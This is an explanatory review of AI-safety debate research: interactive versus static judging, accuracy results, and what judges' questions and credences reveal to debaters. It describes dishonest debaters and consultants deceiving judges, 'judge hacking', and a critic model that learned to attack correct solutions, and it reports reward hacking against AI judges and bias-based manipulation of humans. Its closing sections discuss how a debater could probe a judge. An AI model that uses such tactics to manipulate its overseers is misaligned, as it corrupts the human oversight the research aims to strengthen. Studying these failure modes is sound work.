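# Interactive Debate Formats That Let AI Debaters Probe the Judge's Views

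## What is an interactive debate, and what can each party see?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, picks one. The judge says nothing until the verdict in a static debate, but may question the debaters or comment between rounds in an interactive one. Both debaters see what the judge writes during an interactive debate.

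### Why make AI systems argue?

Developers commonly train AI systems to give answers that human raters score highly. This goes wrong when the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one. In *Writeup*, an account of experiments at the AI company OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist little reason to be right.

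Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding a rival AI system. Both systems see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues hope that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer, and that a rival has a reason to expose a lie because doing so wins the game. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

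Their everyday example is deciding where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska, and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument, with each debater choosing its best reply, so the judge never sees a full list of the merits of both places. It ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind.

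Suppose two debaters are asked how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. One debater states the total and the counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the other debater points to it. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After enough splits, they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with modest time who checks answers directly can settle problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle anything in PSPACE, which theorists believe is a much larger class.

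Unlike the arithmetic procedure that judges the prime-counting game, human judges have opinions, which Irving and colleagues listed among their reasons to worry. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues expect the best debaters to learn to influence this bias. That would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt if it is easier to amplify.

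### How experimenters changed the rules

In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters now usually assign the sides. The honest debater argues for the correct answer and the dishonest debater argues for a wrong one. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer.

The 2018 rules also describe a static debate, since the judge only reads and decides. The OpenAI team soon tried letting judges interact with the debaters. Barnes and colleagues found that their debates still didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each, and they moved to a more rigid format in which the judge arbitrates at the end. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) let the judge talk with the debaters again.

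They also introduced the usual comparison for debate, which they call consultancy. A single consultant argues for one answer, which is correct half of the time, with no opponent. The judge questions the consultant and then decides. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge gets the same amount of text per round in both protocols. Consultancy represents a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the judge cannot trust a persuasive expert and nobody else will correct it.

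### The protocol of Michael and colleagues, turn by turn

The questions concerned science fiction stories that averaged about 28,000 characters in length. The debaters could consult the story, while the judge had never read it and saw only the passages they quoted. In the main experiment, human debaters stood in for future AI systems. Many were from New York University's debate team.

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and states a credence (a probability) for each, with any first thoughts.
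2. Both debaters write opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's.
3. The judge writes up to 750 characters of comment and gives an updated credence. The comment may contain questions, an account of how the judge reads the debate so far, or a demand that one side prove something.
4. Debater A writes up to 750 characters, of which at most 250 may be verified quotation from the story. Debater B then does the same.
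5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the judge decides on one of these turns to stop. The credence at that moment is the verdict.

Both debaters see the judge's comments and running credence, the probability that the judge reports at each turn. The opening credence gave them almost no information. Because the judge had not read the story, it was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Later credences were more informative. Debates between humans lasted 2.7 rounds on average, so a debater usually had one or two chances to respond to an updated credence.

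Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, and a judge who noticed the delay could have guessed who was lying. The interface therefore held back each pair of speeches until both were ready. The designers let the judge communicate with the debaters because of problems in pilot debates with a silent judge. In those pilots, debaters couldn't tell whether they had refuted a point, judges stayed stuck on basic confusions, and honest debaters tended to stop too early because they overrated their own case.

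### What the scores reward

Each participant tried to maximise an average score over many debates. The two formulas are:

Judge's score = log₂(final credence in the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued the debate)

Debater's score = log₂(judge's final credence in that debater's answer)

The logarithm of a probability is zero at certainty and falls steeply as the probability approaches zero. Ignoring the penalty for continuing, a judge who stops at 50% scores −1. A judge who stops with 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.15, and one who stops with 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.3. Statisticians call this rule strictly proper because judges get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a judge who believes an answer is 70% likely can expect −0.88 by reporting 70% and −1.10 by reporting 90%.

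The penalty of 0.05 keeps judges from prolonging a debate until they have seen most of the story. The penalty is small. Michael and colleagues calculate that a judge at 90% confidence gains from another round even if it raises confidence by only two percentage points. Debaters receive no such penalty, because it would give a debater that expected to lose a reason to lose quickly, perhaps by arguing badly.

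Debaters can also track their score from the judge's running credence, because its logarithm is the score that a debater would receive if the judge stopped at once. Michael and colleagues remark that the scoring rule is strictly proper at intermediate turns as well, so the judge has no reason to mislead the debaters. This seems too strong, because only the final credence enters the score. A judge who thought that feigning doubt would draw out better evidence could do so without any scoring penalty.

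In one published transcript, the debaters argued over why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to the Cubans. Debater A had the correct answer, that he wanted the Cubans as scapegoats. Debater B argued that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The judge initially gave A a 50% chance of being right, then lowered it to 30% after the opening statements, explaining that A's evidence had not mentioned arms. A replied, correctly, that its quotation did mention them, and answered two smaller questions. The judge apologised, raised the figure to 60%, and added that A would win if the arms deal turned out to be part of a plan to frame the Cubans. A used its next turn to quote a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge then raised the figure to 99% and stopped.

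The honest debater and the judge both benefited here. But the judge had told both sides what would settle the matter, so a dishonest debater could have used the same sentence to look for a passage that seemed to fit it.

### Three other designs

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the science fiction stories and used large language models, AI systems trained on text, as debaters. Both debaters write simultaneously in each of three rounds. In the interactive version, the judge may ask for a clarification or direct a question at one side after each round, and this statement joins the transcript for everyone to read. The rules don't include a running credence from the judge. Each debater also has a scratchpad that the other players never see, where it can reason about the judge.

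Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which a judge's opinions were worth knowing. Their human judges held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had to decide whether specific claims about it were true. Each judge first recorded an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Three rounds of debate followed, with debater A going first, then debater B, then the judge.

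The debaters in that study did not see the judge's first answer. Their standard instructions, printed in the appendix, contain the claim, the side to defend, a set of reference sources and, from the second round on, the transcript so far, but no information about the judge. Debaters were instructed to answer the judge's questions in whatever way most supports their own argument, and the instructions include the line "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". In a separate experiment with AI models playing the judges, Rahman and colleagues gave some debaters a profile of the judge, with age, politics, religion and answers to thirteen questions about COVID-19, and told them to use it to their advantage.

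Even without a profile, debaters can learn a good deal about a judge's views from a question the judge asks. One human judge assessed the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to COVID-19, which the dataset marks as false. The judge asked whether the higher levels were only initial or lasted. Debater B, the honest one, called this question key in its next speech and built its case on how long antibodies last. B still lost, because the judge moved from leaning slightly towards "false" to "true", and complained that B had shifted the focus away from the claim.

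Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a static debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Judges picked one of two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development and said how confident they were. They then read a finished debate, with three turns per debater, and answered again. The researchers recorded the judges' prior beliefs but did not show them to the debaters. Judges asked questions only in consultancy.

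| Study | What the judge does before the verdict | What the debaters see of this | What they do not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Comments and reports a credence on every turn | All comments and all credences | Nothing that the judge reports |
| Khan and colleagues, interactive version | May make a statement after each round | The statements | The judge's confidence, which comes with the verdict |
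| Rahman and colleagues, human judges | Records an answer and a confidence, then comments in each of three rounds | The comments | The first answer and its confidence |
| Carro and colleagues | Records an answer and a confidence, then reads a finished debate | Nothing | The first answer, its confidence and the prior belief |

### The same channel runs both ways

An interactive debater can adapt to the judge it faces, whereas a static debater can rely only on what its training has taught it about what people find convincing. In the Pashkov debate, the judge reported leaning towards B because A's evidence did not mention arms. This was a misreading, and because the judge had voiced it, A, the honest debater, could correct it by pointing back to the quotation. But B also learned which way the judge leaned and why. A dishonest debater can use such remarks to learn which errors the judge is inclined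 to make, and may then win by exploiting them instead of by arguing better, which researchers call judge hacking. The case for interactive debate therefore depends on whether the judge gains more from steering the debaters than the dishonest debater gains from learning the judge's views.

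## Does a judge who asks questions reach better verdicts?

In the most direct test so far, human judges who could question the debaters were right no more often than judges who only read the finished debate. This surprised the researchers, who had expected that letting judges ask questions would help.

### What a question can do

A judge who speaks can clear up a confusion before it determines the verdict, as happened in the Pashkov debate. The judge can also tell both sides which disputed point would settle the matter, so they don't spend their short speeches on other points. If one side asserts something without support, the judge can ask for the passage that proves it. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could also set rules of conduct, for instance by warning that they will punish any exposed lie as heavily as possible or by requiring each side to answer every claim.

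A judge's questions can improve the verdict only by improving the speeches that follow. For that to happen, the judge must have a doubt that a more targeted speech would remove, a debater must be able to write that speech, and the debate must have a round left for it.

### From silent judges to talking ones

In the pilot debates that Michael and colleagues began in autumn 2022, judges stayed silent and the two debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters could bait an opponent into repeating the same points. The format also led to confusion and early endings, so the researchers let judges speak. They attributed the early endings to the "curse of knowledge", meaning that an honest debater who has read the story struggles to imagine how the argument looks to someone who hasn't.

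These are the designers' impressions, and they give no accuracy figures for the pilots. The new protocol also changed two things at once, letting the judge speak and letting the judge, instead of the debaters, decide when to stop. The old stopping rule may therefore have contributed more to the early endings than the judge's silence did. Some debates still ended early under the new rule. Judges had stopped after a single round in 25% of the debates they got wrong. In another 8%, they stopped immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could answer their latest reasoning.

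Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges in the main experiment. It used questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that readers with unlimited time got right. Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy because some questions had arguable answers. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. When GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were correct in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference.

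Judges could talk in both protocols, so the ten-point gap measures the value of having an opponent. The experiment had no static debates for comparison, so it couldn't measure the value of questions. Michael and colleagues list questions among the likely reasons why their debates helped judges when Parrish and colleagues, using the same collection of stories in 2022, had found no significant benefit. But the 2022 debates lasted only one or two turns, and their judges could skim the story for 90 seconds. Either difference could explain the contrast.

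### The direct comparison

Khan and colleagues ran the missing comparison, with four versions of the task.

| Version | Who asks questions during the exchange | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | A human who reads the finished debate |
| Interactive debate | The human judge | The human judge |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo, a language model | A human who reads the finished exchange |
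| Interactive consultancy | The human judge | The human judge |

Over four weeks, 21 human judges answered 47 questions and gave 953 judgements across the four versions. They had practised for several weeks and received no feedback on their answers after training. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each speech, the model wrote 16 drafts and another copy chose the most persuasive. Speeches were limited to 150 words. Every debate ran for three rounds, so a judge in an interactive debate could intervene twice before the last speeches.

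Judge accuracy was identical in static and interactive debate. Judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% accurate with consultancy, and debate did better in both the static and interactive versions. Khan and colleagues had expected questions to help because judges can use them to steer a debate towards whatever they are most unsure about.

If the 953 judgements were spread evenly, each version of debate had about 240. The margin of error on the difference between versions would then be roughly six percentage points either way, and somewhat more because the same debate questions and judges recur. A large benefit from letting the judge ask questions is therefore unlikely, but a benefit of four or five points could have gone unnoticed.

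Khan and colleagues also tested AI judges on 400 questions. GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters, and several language models then read the same transcripts and gave their verdicts. Interaction lowered accuracy, and none of the judge models did better with it. These were models from 2023 with marked weaknesses as judges. They favoured longer arguments, for example, and some changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how interaction affects human judges or the much stronger models of 2026.

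Later researchers mostly treated the question as settled. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate and consultancy on 128 questions from each of nine tasks, using only AI judges. They left out interactive debate because Khan and colleagues had found no improvement from it, but they still had judges ask questions in consultancy.

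Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the judge ask questions between rounds of debates in which one model proposes an answer and a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. The debates were about programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. In preliminary trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the questions had no significant effect on accuracy, and the researchers dropped them for simplicity. The evidence against questions in debate consists of one experiment with human judges, a larger run with the AI judges of 2023, and these preliminary trials, on tasks where the judge could check the answer without help.

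### Why questions may have made no difference

Most of the wrong verdicts came from problems that a judge's question doesn't easily fix. Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every debate that a human judge got wrong. In 67% of them, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. Often the story contained a passage that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved an opponent's claim, and the debater either missed it or repeated a quotation it had already used. A judge who asks such a debater for better evidence may get none. The honest debater failed to address the judge's questions in only 5% of the wrongly judged debates, or about three.

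A good question might have helped with some of the errors in the same analysis. In 26% of them, the honest debater hadn't responded adequately to the other side's arguments, and a judge who noticed this could have demanded a reply. But the problem persisted in the human debates of Michael and colleagues, where judges spoke on every turn. Among the debates that judges got wrong, the debaters failed to engage with each other in 21%, and the honest debater held back useful evidence in 46%.

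An opponent may also be better at questioning than the judge. The honest debater has read the story, so it knows which claims are weak and which passages the other side is avoiding. Michael and colleagues found that consultants quoted more new text per round than two debaters combined (402 characters versus 362). They suggest that a judge in a debate can give some credit to a claim the opponent fails to refute, but has little reason to trust a consultant's claim without proof. If so, having an opponent reduces the judge's need to ask for evidence.

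Later speeches may also change few verdicts, in which case questions that shape those speeches would have little effect. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates and consultancies from three turns to one and found no significant effect. Elasky and colleagues found that, in the model pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether or not they saw the speeches after the opening ones. This explanation fits AI judges better than human ones. Of the 16 human judges in Khan and colleagues' study who answered a survey, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% said more than three rounds would be useful.

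The interactive debates in that study were also a limited form of the idea, since the judge had two chances to speak and gave no running credence. Nobody has compared the fuller exchange designed by Michael and colleagues to debates with a silent judge under otherwise equal conditions.

Accuracy would also be equal if questions helped both sides, changing many individual verdicts but not the average. To distinguish this from questions having no effect, an experimenter would need to track how each debater used the judge's remarks, as well as who won.

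### Questions matter more without an opponent

In consultancy, only the judge can bring out evidence that the consultant would prefer to hide. Judges' failure to do so was the most common source of error in both studies, figuring in 52% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies and 74% of those in Khan and colleagues' consultancies. A dishonest consultant would quote passages that seemed to support its answer and avoid the ones that disproved it. When judges asked for contrary evidence, they often got none and couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or the story didn't contain any.

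Participants in the earlier study met regularly to discuss cases that had gone wrong and worked out tactics for questioning consultants. They advised judges to ask for a longer version of a quotation, or for text from a part of the story the consultant had not covered, chosen at random if necessary. Judges could also describe the best case for the opposing answer and ask the consultant to disprove it, which pushed consultants to search for more evidence and gave judges more chances to catch a lie. Asking for evidence against the opposing answer worked better than asking for evidence in its favour, because a consultant could answer a request for supporting evidence by saying the story contained none.

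Dishonest consultants adapted as well. Participants advised them to say flatly that no contrary evidence existed, or to act cooperative when the judge grew suspicious. Judges learned not to trust a consultant just for engaging with their questions, but dishonest human consultants still deceived them 40% of the time. GPT-4 lied less skilfully. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% where it argued for the right one.

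Extra rounds of questioning also appear to help in consultancy. When Khan and colleagues ran debate and consultancy for up to six rounds with AI judges, more rounds raised accuracy in consultancy but not in debate. Dishonest consultants became less persuasive as the exchange went on, and the researchers suspect that an AI judge becomes less inclined to go along with a consultant as the questions accumulate. However, GPT-4-Turbo asked questions even in their static consultancy, so they had no baseline without questions. It made no significant difference whether the person giving the verdict or a separate model asked the questions.

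Even so, letting judges ask questions does not make up for the lack of an opposing debater. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, judges could question the AI systems in both protocols. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Judges who started with the correct answer and then met a consultant arguing for the wrong one kept the correct answer only 49.3% of the time. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges either read a debate without asking questions or questioned a single consultant. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and did not change significantly with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

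### Invented stories give judges little to reveal

Researchers want to know whether debate can bring a non-expert's verdicts up to the level of an expert's. They hide a story from the judge because this creates a gap in knowledge that they can reproduce and score. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers behind the New York University experiment calls the hidden story a proxy and cautions that the result covers only one domain.

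Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues began with almost no opinion. In 97% of debates, their opening credence was between 35% and 65%. Khan and colleagues found that people who saw only the question and the two answers picked the right one 60% of the time, not far above chance. Such judges form their views from the debate itself, so they have little else to reveal to a debater who questions them. Dishonest debaters did sometimes exploit a judge's false intuition about a story, but the judges had no political loyalties or moral convictions for them to use.

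The comparison of static and interactive debate is limited evidence about the danger of judges revealing their views, because these judges had few established views to reveal and nobody had trained the debater models to extract them. Equal accuracy under these conditions does not show that a judge can safely talk with debaters about a contested question.

It may also understate the benefit, because a question about why a fictional spy sold guns gives a judge few personal beliefs or values to disclose. Someone who doubts a claim about vaccines may do so because of a bad experience with a doctor or a statistic they misread years ago. A debater who never hears the reason may spend three rounds answering objections that the judge doesn't hold. On a moral question, a judge's remark might show that they care more about fairness than cost, and the honest debater would then know which considerations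 are worth raising.

The experiments with opinionated judges do not show whether asking questions improves verdicts, because neither study compared silent judges with judges who could speak. Rahman and colleagues let judges speak in every debate, and accuracy rose by about seven points both for judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and for sceptical ones. Carro and colleagues kept judges silent in every debate, and accuracy rose by about 16 points. The larger gain is not evidence that silence works better, because the two studies used different claims and debaters, and their judges started from very different levels of accuracy. A fair test would take one set of contested claims, record each judge's view in advance, and assign judges at random to static or interactive debates. It would also need dishonest debaters that try to use what the judge tells them.

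## What do a judge's questions and running scores give away?

Debaters can learn from a judge's remarks which answer the judge currently favours, what the judge values, and what the judge doesn't know. A debater can tell whether its case is working from the answer the judge favours, and can choose arguments that suit the judge's values. A gap in the judge's knowledge does no harm if the honest debater fills it, but the dishonest debater may fill it first with a misleading quotation.

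### Six signals, from most to least explicit

Suppose two debaters argue over whether a city should close its centre to cars. The judge's most explicit signal is a stated credence. A judge who reports a 70% credence that the city should do so reveals which side they currently favour and how confident they are, but not the reasons or values behind that view. A series of reports reveals more, because debaters can see which rounds changed the judge's credence. Under the rules of Michael and colleagues, however, the judge reports only after both debaters have spoken, so neither can be sure which speech caused a change.

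A judge's stated reason can reveal their verdict, their values and their factual beliefs. "I lean towards closing it because clean air matters more to me than trade" reveals a verdict and a value. If the judge's reason is instead that "the shops can take deliveries at the back", it reveals the verdict and a factual belief, which may be wrong.

A judge can also place the burden of proof on one side, for instance by announcing a plan to vote for closure unless the other debater shows that shops would fail. Both debaters then know the default verdict and the missing fact that would overturn it. Some burdens reveal less, since a judge may ask one side for proof simply because it made the more surprising claim.

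A judge who states no opinion still reveals something by choosing whom to question. A judge who questions only the debater opposing closure may doubt that debater's case, or may just have found the debater's last speech unclear. The choice is weak evidence about the verdict and provides little information about the judge's values.

The wording of a question can reveal more. "How many shops would close?" shows that the judge doesn't know the number and considers trade relevant. "Why should residents breathe fumes so that shoppers can park?" shows what the judge values and probably the judge's verdict. Michael and colleagues expect such implicit cues to matter once debaters answer real users, whose questions may be ambiguous. Debaters might then have to infer the user's goals and values from these cues.

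A judge's decision to continue is the least explicit signal. Under Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, the judge loses 0.05 points for each additional round. A judge who is 99% sure and stops can expect a score of −0.08, so even this judge would gain by continuing if the next round were certain to settle the question. Debaters can therefore infer that some doubt remains, but not which way the judge leans or what the doubt concerns. Real judges often stopped sooner than the researchers thought they should, perhaps because another round also takes time and effort, so a judge who continues probably has more doubt than the formula implies.

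### Traces in debate records

Judges in past experiments often stated their leanings. Khan and colleagues trained a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to judge debates, using 569 examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. They removed the judge's last message from the examples because judges often wrote something like "I'm leaning towards A". Human judges were usually right, so the model could have learned to copy their leaning instead of weighing the arguments. When the researchers put a few sample debates into an AI judge's instructions, they removed all the judges' messages.

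The debaters in the original experiment hardly needed the judge's remarks to tell which side the judge favored, since they saw the judge's credence on every turn. But in formats without running credences, judges who can write freely can still reveal their verdict through such remarks.

Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge the transcripts from their human trials. The model was generally overconfident, but its confidence matched its accuracy better on interactive debates than on static ones. They think this is likely because the model could read the human judge's messages, which could be tested by deleting the messages and running the model again. One result doesn't fit this explanation very well. In consultancy, how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy hardly depended on whether a human or GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions. Hints from human judges should have helped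 there too, although those judges were wrong more often, which would have made their hints less useful.

It is harder to establish whether debaters acted on what judges gave away. Michael and colleagues found that the dishonest debater had played to a judge's false intuition in 29% (about seven) of the human debates that judges got wrong. Khan and colleagues blamed mistaken intuition for only 5% of wrong verdicts in debate. Judges disclosed far more in the earlier experiment, which may explain the difference. But its debaters were also skilled humans instead of language models, and a skilled debater can often guess a judge's intuition from the debate question alone.

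### What a debater can infer from one challenge

A debater can use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, to estimate a judge's leaning from a question. The figures here are invented. Suppose a debater initially thinks the judge is equally likely to lean towards A or B. In any round, a judge leaning towards A challenges debater B with probability 0.6, and a judge leaning towards B does so with probability 0.3. The judge then challenges B:

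P(judge leans towards A) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.67

A second, independent challenge to B raises the estimate again:

P(judge leans towards A) = (0.67 × 0.6) / (0.67 × 0.6 + 0.33 × 0.3) = 0.80

The calculation is easier in odds. A judge who leans towards A is twice as likely to challenge B as one who doesn't, so each challenge doubles the odds of that leaning, from 1:1 to 2:1 and then to 4:1. Silence is also evidence. If the judge had not challenged B in the first round, the estimate would have fallen from 50% to 36%.

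Two challenges from the same judge are rarely independent evidence of which side the judge favours. A judge who gets an evasive answer may repeat the question whichever way they lean, so the repetition tells the debater little more. The debater also needs to know how often judges challenge the side they favour and how often they challenge the other side. Some judges test the side they favour, and a challenge from one of them would suggest support. No published debate experiment seems to report these rates.

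### What questions reveal at the US Supreme Court

The closest measurements come from the Supreme Court of the United States, where nine justices question the lawyers for both sides before voting. Chief Justice John Roberts examined 28 cases, and in 24 of them the justices had asked more questions of the side that went on to lose.

Epstein, Landes and Posner (2010), in *Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court*, tested whether the side that receives more questions is more likely to lose, using 2,952 cases from the 1979 to 2007 terms. Petitioners won 62% of the time overall, but 71% when they received fewer questions than their opponent and 53% when they received more. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for the subject of the case and the federal government's involvement. They note that Johnson and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2009 using the 1979 to 1995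 terms.

Receiving fewer questions multiplied a petitioner's odds of winning by about 1.5, and receiving more divided them by about the same amount. Knowing only which side nine justices questioned more is therefore weaker evidence than a single challenge from the judge in the invented example, which changed the odds by a factor of two. Large imbalances were more informative. In the researchers' model, a petitioner who received 125 questions had only a 33% chance of winning if the other side received the average of 56.

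Epstein and colleagues offer two explanations. A justice who already doubts one side's case may question that side to test whether the case is weak. A justice who has mostly decided may instead use hostile questions to persuade the other justices. A debate judge who sits alone has no colleagues to persuade, so their questions may be less lopsided than a justice's. The justices also tended to use more words when questioning the side they disagreed with ideologically, so an imbalance can reflect lasting values as well as an opinion about the case.

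The pattern did not hold when petitioners won by five votes to four. In those cases, the justices had asked each side 57.5 questions on average. Question counts therefore predicted the winner least well in the closest cases, where a forecast would be most useful. Justice Kennedy often cast the deciding vote, and the number of questions he asked each side did not predict it. Justice Thomas almost never spoke, but his votes tended to follow the questions other justices asked.

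Dickinson (2023), in *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court*, built a separate statistical model for each justice to predict votes from the number, timing, tone and wording of that justice's questions. The study covered nearly 1,400 cases from 1998 to 2015. On cases left out of training, the models predicted 73% of votes correctly, compared with 61% for always predicting a vote for the petitioner. Question counts alone predicted 58%, worse than that rule, and wording alone predicted 64%, so most of the gain came from combining the signals.

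The models' accuracy in predicting votes ranged from 87% for Chief Justice Rehnquist to 52% for Justice Sotomayor, whose votes the simple rule predicted better. Justice Kennedy asked almost exactly as many questions of the side he voted for as of the side he voted against, but the model for his votes was still right 75% of the time, ten percentage points better than the simple rule. A judge who asks both sides the same number of questions may still reveal a leaning through other features of the questions.

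Some of these features would be hard for a debater to interpret without a long record of the same judge. Justice Ginsburg tended to vote against lawyers she asked "would you clarify one thing?" but for lawyers she asked "may I ask you to clarify?" Kennedy often asked lawyers whether they wanted the Court to write an opinion endorsing some extreme view. This sounds hostile, but he tended to vote for the lawyers he asked. Dickinson also found that hostile phrases predicted every justice's votes better than friendly ones did. However, some predictive phrases merely identified the lawyer or showed which side was the petitioner, so the 73% probably overstates how much the justices' questions revealed their attitudes.

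Observers can also predict many votes before oral argument, from the subject of the case and the justices' past decisions. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) compares a language model trained with transcripts of the arguments to one trained without them. The model with transcripts predicted 74% of votes and 82% of case outcomes in the term that began in October 2024. The transcripts improved predictions a great deal for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor, but hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. These differences come from a single term. The transcripts also include the lawyers' answers and the other justices' questions, so the improvement for a justice may not come from that justice's own questions.

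Dickinson's models were worse at predicting votes from questions for Sotomayor than for any other justice, yet argument data considerably improved the predictions of her votes by Stiglitz's model. The two studies cover different years and use different data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that what a judge gives away depends partly on the skill of whoever is interpreting it.

Readers can also be confidently wrong. *Chatrie v. United States* concerned police warrants for the location records of phones in a given area. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to permit them. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search, as Feldman (2026) recounts in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*

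Spoken questions can also give away a judge's view through vocal pitch, a signal that typed debates remove. Dietrich, Enos and Sen (2019), in *Emotional Arousal Predicts Voting on the US Supreme Court*, found that the pitch of a justice's voice contains information about the vote beyond what the words convey.

### Can debaters trust a running credence?

Only the judge's final credence counts towards their score. Earlier reports matter only because they affect what the debaters write next, and a false report may sometimes lead to better speeches than a true one. Michael and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that judges never have a reason to misreport their earlier credences.

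Under the debaters' scoring, a debater who sees that the judge already gives its answer a 95% probability can gain at most 0.07 points by arguing further. A debater who sees 50% can gain up to a full point, so it has much more reason to search the story for a decisive passage.

Suppose a judge believes that answer A is 80% likely. Again, the figures are invented. The judge has three options:

| What the judge does | Chance that the next round settles the question | Judge's expected score |
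|---|---|---|
| Stops now and reports 80% | No further round | −0.72 |
| Reports 80% and continues | 25% | −0.59 |
| Reports 50% and continues | 50% | −0.41 |

The scores include the 0.05 penalty for continuing and assume that the judge learns nothing from a round that doesn't settle the question. In both cases where the debate continues, the judge reports honestly at the end. Pretending to be unsure in the middle gains 0.18 points because it makes the debaters work harder. A judge could also report 50% throughout to hide which way they lean from the dishonest debater.

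Misreporting has drawbacks that this example leaves out. Debaters may use their short speeches to address doubts the judge doesn't have, and leave real misreadings, like the one in the Pashkov debate, uncorrected. If judges often feigned doubt, debaters would learn to ignore their reports. A judge therefore has a reason to misreport only in some situations.

It is unclear from the records whether judges feigned doubt. Participants in the experiment by Michael and colleagues advised judges in consultancies to hide their frustration, so they had at least thought about what a judge's messages gave away. In the human debates, judges who reported less than 90% confidence tended to be right more often than their stated confidence implied. Feigned doubt would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary caution. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were also underconfident in debates, including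 static ones, where they had no debaters to influence.

Scoring the earlier reports as well would weaken the incentive. If the report in the example counted in full, the judge would lose 0.28 points in expectation by claiming 50% instead of 80%, more than the 0.18 gained from better speeches.

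## How would a debater probe a judge, and when is it worth a turn?

A probe is worth a turn if the judge's response is likely to change how the debater argues, and if that change raises the debater's chance of winning by more than losing the turn lowers it. Probing helps little when the debater can already guess the judge's leaning, and it can backfire when judges realise why the debater is asking.

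### What a debater learns before the debate starts

Developers train debaters by rewarding them for winning, so a debater can learn what persuades judges in general before it meets a particular one. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a LessWrong forum post, describes debates about competition maths problems in which one model proposed a solution and another, the critic, attacked it. During training, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In one version, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then denounced it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge, a smaller language model, increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic didn't need to probe the judge because it faced the same one in every debate and could reuse whatever had worked before.

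Models can also learn a judge's weaknesses without an opponent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team trained a single model by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), using an AI judge's scores as the reward. The scores kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell.

Human judges also share weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had altered one side's speeches to exploit a common bias, for example by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies. The alterations required no knowledge of the person judging, and they moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This probably overstates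 what a debater could gain in practice, because the researchers kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The opponent's speeches also stayed the same, so nobody pointed out the fallacies.

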